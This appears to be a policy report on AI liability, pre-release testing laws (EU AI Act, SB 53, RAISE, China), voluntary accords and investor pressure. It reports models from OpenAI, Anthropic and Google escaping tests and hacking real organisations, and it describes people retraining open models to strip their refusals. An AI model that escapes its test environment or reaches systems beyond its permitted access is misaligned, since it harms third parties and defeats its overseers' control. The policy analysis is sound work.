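The sample also omits many of the most relevant developers, because private companies don't file these documents. OpenAI, which is private, was involved in more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. SpaceX was still private in January, so the 1,901 could not include the Grok images. Deliberate misuse makes up 43 per cent of all the incidents but only 8 per cent of those the researchers could match.

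A company can also pay for an incident through a fall in its share price. Allmendinger and colleagues cite work by Tianqi Jiang and others, who found that share prices react less to an incident when the company had already disclosed the risk. Investors may have allowed for the risk when they bought the shares. The finding compares one group of incidents with another, so it doesn't show how much of the harm companies pay for. The same measurement can't be made for Grok because xAI had no publicly traded shares when the scandal broke.

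Some companies have faced serious consequences and then changed what they do. Meta shut down Facebook's face-recognition system eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement in Illinois. Cruise, a self-driving car company, recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute such changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press, not to the companies' disclosures. But public information can help create that pressure. Injuries in American mines fell after a law required operators to include their safety records in their financial filings.

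### Liability for open weights

Much of the evidence against Grok exists because xAI ran the model itself. Grok posted its pictures in public, so researchers could sample and count them. xAI could connect a request to an account and sue the user. When the company restricted the feature, outsiders could see that it had been able to.

When someone runs a downloaded image model at home, as the offenders the Internet Watch Foundation studied did, no company has a record of the request. Police who find a picture may not be able to tell which model made it, especially if the user has left out the marks that identify AI-generated images. Even in the incident databases, which cover both hosted and open models, 1,706 of the 3,828 misuse cases have no company listed as the provider or deployer of the AI.

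Even when the model can be identified, it may be hard to hold its developer liable. Suppose a developer publishes an image model that refuses to make nude pictures of real people. A stranger retrains it to remove the refusals and posts the new version on a hosting site, and a student uses it to make a nude picture of a classmate. The developer can blame the stranger for removing the safeguard, and the stranger may be anonymous. American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, which might help the hosting site. The classmate can sue the student, who may have no money to pay damages.

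She would have a better case against the developer if it had skipped a precaution that others commonly take. For example, it might have trained its model on sexual images even though it knew that people would use the model to undress others. She would still have to convince a court that the developer should have foreseen this use, and that filtering the data would have prevented the picture. If the student could easily have used another open model, the developer would use the marginal-risk argument as a legal defence, claiming that its own release made no difference.

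The cases against Musk's companies won't settle these questions, because they concern a service the companies ran and advertised. Virginia's claim rests partly on what X told the public about its safeguards. A developer that gives away its model's weights and says plainly that users can remove the refusals has made no such promise, so a state would need a different legal argument.

If courts hold developers liable for hosted models but not for published weights, a developer could reduce its legal risk by publishing a dangerous model's weights and giving up control of it.

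## Can laws and investors make testing a condition of release?

Lawmakers can require testing before a release, and investors can refuse to fund a developer that won't test. Courts usually act after someone has been hurt.

Safety laws for AI differ in how much they demand. If a law only requires developers to publish a safety policy, a company can comply by describing weak tests and carrying them out. A law that requires testing makes the company look for dangers, but the company may still release a model that does badly on the tests. Officials can overrule the company's decision only if the law gives them the power to block the release.

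| Law | Developers covered | Duties before release | Open weights | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the most advanced models | Those offering a model in the EU that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train | Notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks | Covered | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
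| California's SB 53 | Those using more than 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it, and publish a report on each new model | Covered | $1 million per violation | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California | Covered | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | From 1 January 2027 |
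| China's rules for generative AI services | Those offering a service to the public in mainland China | Pass a security assessment and file with the regulator | Covered once someone runs a public service on them | 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover | Since August 2023 |

An operation is one calculation done during training, such as a multiplication. If a rented chip costs $2 an hour and does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million and 10²⁶ about $140 million.

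### American law: publishing and following a policy

SB 53 makes safety frameworks, which had been voluntary, a legal duty for large developers. They must explain how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, which the law defines as killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. When they release a model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and any part outsiders played in them. If xAI had met the law's size thresholds and released Grok 4 under it without any safety report, California's attorney general could have sued.

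But the developer chooses its own tests and thresholds. It may also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore does little to stop a developer from weakening its promises, though it does stop it from breaking them secretly.

Vague promises are also hard to enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only when a model combined high hacking ability with long-range autonomy. The allegation has led to no publicly known penalty. The maximum penalty, $1 million, is small compared with the $20 billion that xAI raised in January.

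The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have gone further than California's law by banning large developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the act close to California's law. New York will still require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days.

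Federal testing is voluntary. In May 2026 CAISI agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. The developers may supply versions of their models with fewer safeguards. xAI may now get more outside testing than you would expect from its F in the Safety Index.

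In August the White House and the leading companies discussed a wider framework for government review before launch. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that they had no plans to publish the details. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) described smaller laboratories' complaints about the secrecy. A start-up can't prepare for a review without knowing what the reviewers want, and the public can't tell whether a bad result would delay a launch.

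In December 2025, President Trump also ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so SB 53 binds developers unless Congress or a court overrides it.

### The EU: a duty to test

The EU's rules come closer to making testing a condition of release. Developers must notify the European Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, and must "assess and mitigate systemic risks", in the Commission's words. The AI Act also requires adversarial testing, or red-teaming. Most of the relevant developers have signed a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out how to comply. Under the Code, they should release a model only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable, so the decision still rests with the developer.

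The Act exempts developers of less powerful open-weight models from some of its technical documentation requirements if their licence is free and open. The exemption does not apply to models powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. Özcan and colleagues note that the Code emphasises safeguards and documentation before release because open weights are hard to monitor afterwards.

Mistral had reportedly committed to the Code, although the Safety Index later found no published safety framework at the company. Both could be true, because a developer may send its framework to the regulator without publishing it. European officials may therefore know more about Mistral's testing than the index's reviewers do.

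Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and access to models for evaluation, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* adds that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing an information request, and that its powers apply wherever the company has its headquarters. A fine of 3 per cent of SpaceX's 2025 revenue would be about $560 million, a much more serious threat than California's $1 million.

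However, developers don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model. This matters most for open-weight models, because ordering a developer to withdraw one doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. The Commission would have to act before publication, and it may not learn of the danger in time.

The EU AI Office has few staff to evaluate models. The unit responsible had 36 when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

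Since 2 December 2026, the EU has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Such a ban is easier to apply than a duty to assess risk, because an inspector can test what the product does. A similar ban on AI help with biological weapons would be harder to write, since the same answer may help both a vaccine researcher and a terrorist.

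### China: filing before launch

China has the closest thing to a licence. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public must first pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator. Under a national standard, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model must answer at least 90 per cent of a sample acceptably, refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse, and refuse no more than 5 per cent of harmless questions.

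Chinese regulators enforce their rules. In 2024, for example, a local regulator in Chongqing ordered a company to stop offering ChatGPT without an assessment. But the assessment mostly covers content, including political content. Özcan and colleagues find that the rules put less emphasis on problems specific to advanced AI, such as how to test for unexpected abilities.

The rules cover only services offered to the public in China, not research or model weights themselves. A Chinese developer could therefore publish a model for foreigners to download without filing it, but most large developers also run chatbots in China and have to file those.

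### A small firm modifies a powerful model

Suppose a five-person company in Lyon downloads a Chinese open-weight model, trains it to stop refusing requests and publishes the new weights. The original developer used 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train the model. The Lyon company used 10²¹, which would cost about $1,400 at the prices above.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if its own training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Here that would be 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would cost about $28 million. The Lyon company used one twenty-thousandth of that, so the rules for general-purpose models don't require it to test anything or notify anyone. It is also far below the American thresholds. The Chinese rules would apply only if it offered a service in China.

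Other laws still bind the company. If it runs a chatbot on the model, it has to tell people in the EU that they are talking to a machine. If it sold an image tool that undressed real people without their consent, it would break the December ban. Victims might also sue, but proving who caused the harm would be difficult.

The original developer has many more duties. If it offers the model in the EU, it has to notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, even though the weights are free. Under the Code, testers should be as skilled as the people likely to misuse the model. For open weights, that should include being able to retrain it. A conscientious developer would therefore test a copy with the refusals removed, as the makers of Apertus did.

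California's SB 53 would require nothing from this developer because the model was trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A developer with a larger model might still face only light requirements, because the main ones apply only to companies that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue, for instance, was about $300 million in June 2026.

So nobody has a clear legal duty to test the version the Lyon company publishes, although it is the most dangerous one. Lawmakers could lower the threshold for modified models, but that would also cover thousands of harmless projects, such as a model retrained to write better Breton. It makes more sense to require the original developer to test for the effects of such changes, because the developer has the money and expertise and can test once, before anyone has the weights.

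### Does the EU's law cover accidents during testing?

The first test of the Commission's powers concerns Anthropic and OpenAI, the two developers with the best safety grades. In October the Commission's AI Office sent both companies requests for information about the summer's incidents, in which their models broke out of tests and hacked other organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the companies had volunteered documents but the office found them insufficient.

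The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of use. One question was whether the models run in environments they can't break out of.

Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January (as cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Officially the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. It also wanted to know whether the models had hacked any organisation based in the EU.

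Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. It exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and both companies were running tests when their models escaped. If the exemption covers those tests, a company has to assess the risks of a model it sells but can't be fined for an accident in its own laboratory.

The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Act's wording partly supports this view, because the duty to assess risk covers dangers from a model's development as well as its sale and use. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The companies could answer that such testing means planned trials with real users, and that their models were never supposed to reach the real world.

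The exemption ends when a model goes on the market, so it protects a company less if the model that escaped was already on sale.

The answer matters beyond these two companies. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had got into the systems of three real companies during a security test. If the exemption covers all such accidents, the EU can require developers to test their models but has little power to make them do it safely. A company could also keep a dangerous model in internal use for months without having to satisfy the Commission. If the exemption is very narrow, developers might run fewer realistic tests, because every accident could lead to a fine.

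### Promises to governments

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and OpenAI's president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor should assess the controls, and an independent committee of the board should oversee everyone involved and make sure problems are fixed.

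Outside audits would be a real change for xAI, whose model card for Grok 4.1 mentioned no outside testers. But the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Gan notes that it sets no penalties, doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI and doesn't require them to publish the audits. The public might therefore never learn of serious faults that an auditor finds in a company's controls.

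Microsoft, Mistral and the Chinese developers have not signed the accord. The Chinese developers include Moonshot and Z.ai, which publish some of the strongest open-weight models.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. The Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

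A company can satisfy a promise to test "where appropriate" by deciding that testing isn't appropriate. The shared alerts may be more useful, because if one developer learns that a model can escape through a certain kind of network filter, the others can check their own filters the same day.

Such promises can still matter in law. A state can sue a company that misleads customers about its safeguards, as Virginia has done over Grok, and a signed promise to use outside auditors could help prove its case. Lawmakers can also make the promises legally binding later, a possibility the accord mentions.

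### Investors' letters and the SpaceX share sale

Investors can demand testing without a new law by putting conditions in a contract, voting against directors or refusing to buy shares. SpaceX's share sale in June 2026 was a large opportunity to do so, because the company had just taken over xAI.

SOC Investment Group, which advises pension funds with links to trade unions, wrote to the US securities regulator (the SEC) about the sale. Its letter of 16 June complained that SpaceX had not told investors that most of xAI's co-founders had left between February and late March. It also cited a post in which Musk said that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". SOC argued that SpaceX should have considered whether xAI was still worth what SpaceX had paid for it, and asked whether the SEC had raised this. In May, SOC had already urged the SEC to review SpaceX's disclosures and the independence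 of its auditor.

SpaceX listed its shares four days before the letter and raised $75 billion. It did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026).

The letter is weak evidence about investors' interest in safety. SOC owned no SpaceX shares, and it asked about staff and accounting, not safety tests. The departure of most of a developer's founders could affect safety, but SOC was concerned about xAI's value. The buyers could also read SpaceX's own warning about Grok's "Spicy" mode, and they still bought $75 billion of shares. Some may have judged that the price already reflected the risk.

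SOC had also warned that SpaceX's rules make it hard for shareholders to hold managers accountable. Shareholders who want more testing may therefore have little influence beyond selling their shares.

### Conditions on funding and insurance

A testing condition would work better if investors set it before they pay. Suppose a fund promises a start-up $100 million, half now and half when an outside evaluator confirms that the start-up has tested its next model for help with weapons and hacking. The start-up would have a strong reason to test, and the fund would not need to understand the tests. The fund could use the same kind of contract that makes later payments to a drug company depend on trial results.

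The most promising developers can choose their investors, so a fund that insisted on a month of testing might lose its place to one that didn't. xAI and Moonshot, for example, both raised more than they had sought. Investors have more power over a struggling start-up, but such a company is less likely to have a model that needs the most demanding tests. No investor's condition is publicly known to have delayed or stopped the release of a powerful model.

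Insurers have more reason to ask about safety because they pay when something goes wrong. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, offers insurance for AI agents that have passed an audit, which includes attempts to make them misbehave. A business that wants to sell a customer-service agent to banks may agree to the audit because the banks want the insurance. But the audit covers a particular product, often built on another company's model, and doesn't determine whether a developer may release the model.

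Insurers are also reluctant to cover the largest risks. They can estimate how often a chatbot will misquote a refund policy, but they have no past record from which to price the risk of an engineered pandemic. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, far less than it might have to pay in the lawsuits it faced. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle claims.

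Insurance can't put more pressure on developers to test than liability law does. A developer that publishes open weights and doesn't expect to lose a lawsuit has no reason to buy a policy, so no insurer gets to ask about its tests. A government could make insurance compulsory for models above a certain level of ability, but it would first have to decide what the developer is liable for.

### Objections to legal testing requirements

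Small developers object that testing costs them proportionately more. The thresholds remove much of this problem, because a developer that has used 10²⁶ operations has spent something like $140 million on computing power alone and can afford a report and several rounds of expert red-teaming. The objection is stronger in the EU, where a model that cost $14 million to train can trigger the full duties and the maximum fine is at least €15 million however small the company is.

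Chips also get cheaper, so a fixed compute threshold will apply to smaller companies over time, while better training methods will let developers build dangerous models without reaching it. A threshold based on what a model can do would be fairer, but developers would have to test a model to find out whether the law required testing. The law could solve most of this problem by requiring a short, cheap set of tests for every model above a low compute threshold, and expensive tests only for models that do well on the first set.

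Researchers worry that legal duties will discourage open models, but the EU's threshold leaves room for much public research. Training a model with 70 billion parameters, the size of the larger Apertus, on 15 trillion fragments of text would take about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations by a common rule of thumb, just under the threshold. A university that wanted to publish a much larger model would need help with testing. Swiss public institutes provided such help for Apertus. If the tests showed that the model was too dangerous to publish, researchers would lose something valuable, and supervised access to the weights would be the best remedy.

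Finally, a developer that moves abroad must still follow the EU's rules if it offers its models there, and few would want to give up so many customers. Developers are more likely to withhold particular products. Meta stayed in Europe, for example, but its licence for Llama 4 denied rights to companies based in the EU. Europeans then lose a useful model, and criminals in Europe can ignore the licence and download the weights anyway.

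The objection is therefore strongest for open weights, because a file published in a country without testing rules can reach every other country within hours. A California or EU law can still change what many developers do, since most of them want American and European customers, but it can't bind a developer that is willing to give its model away from somewhere else. China has signed neither the accord nor the Paris Call.
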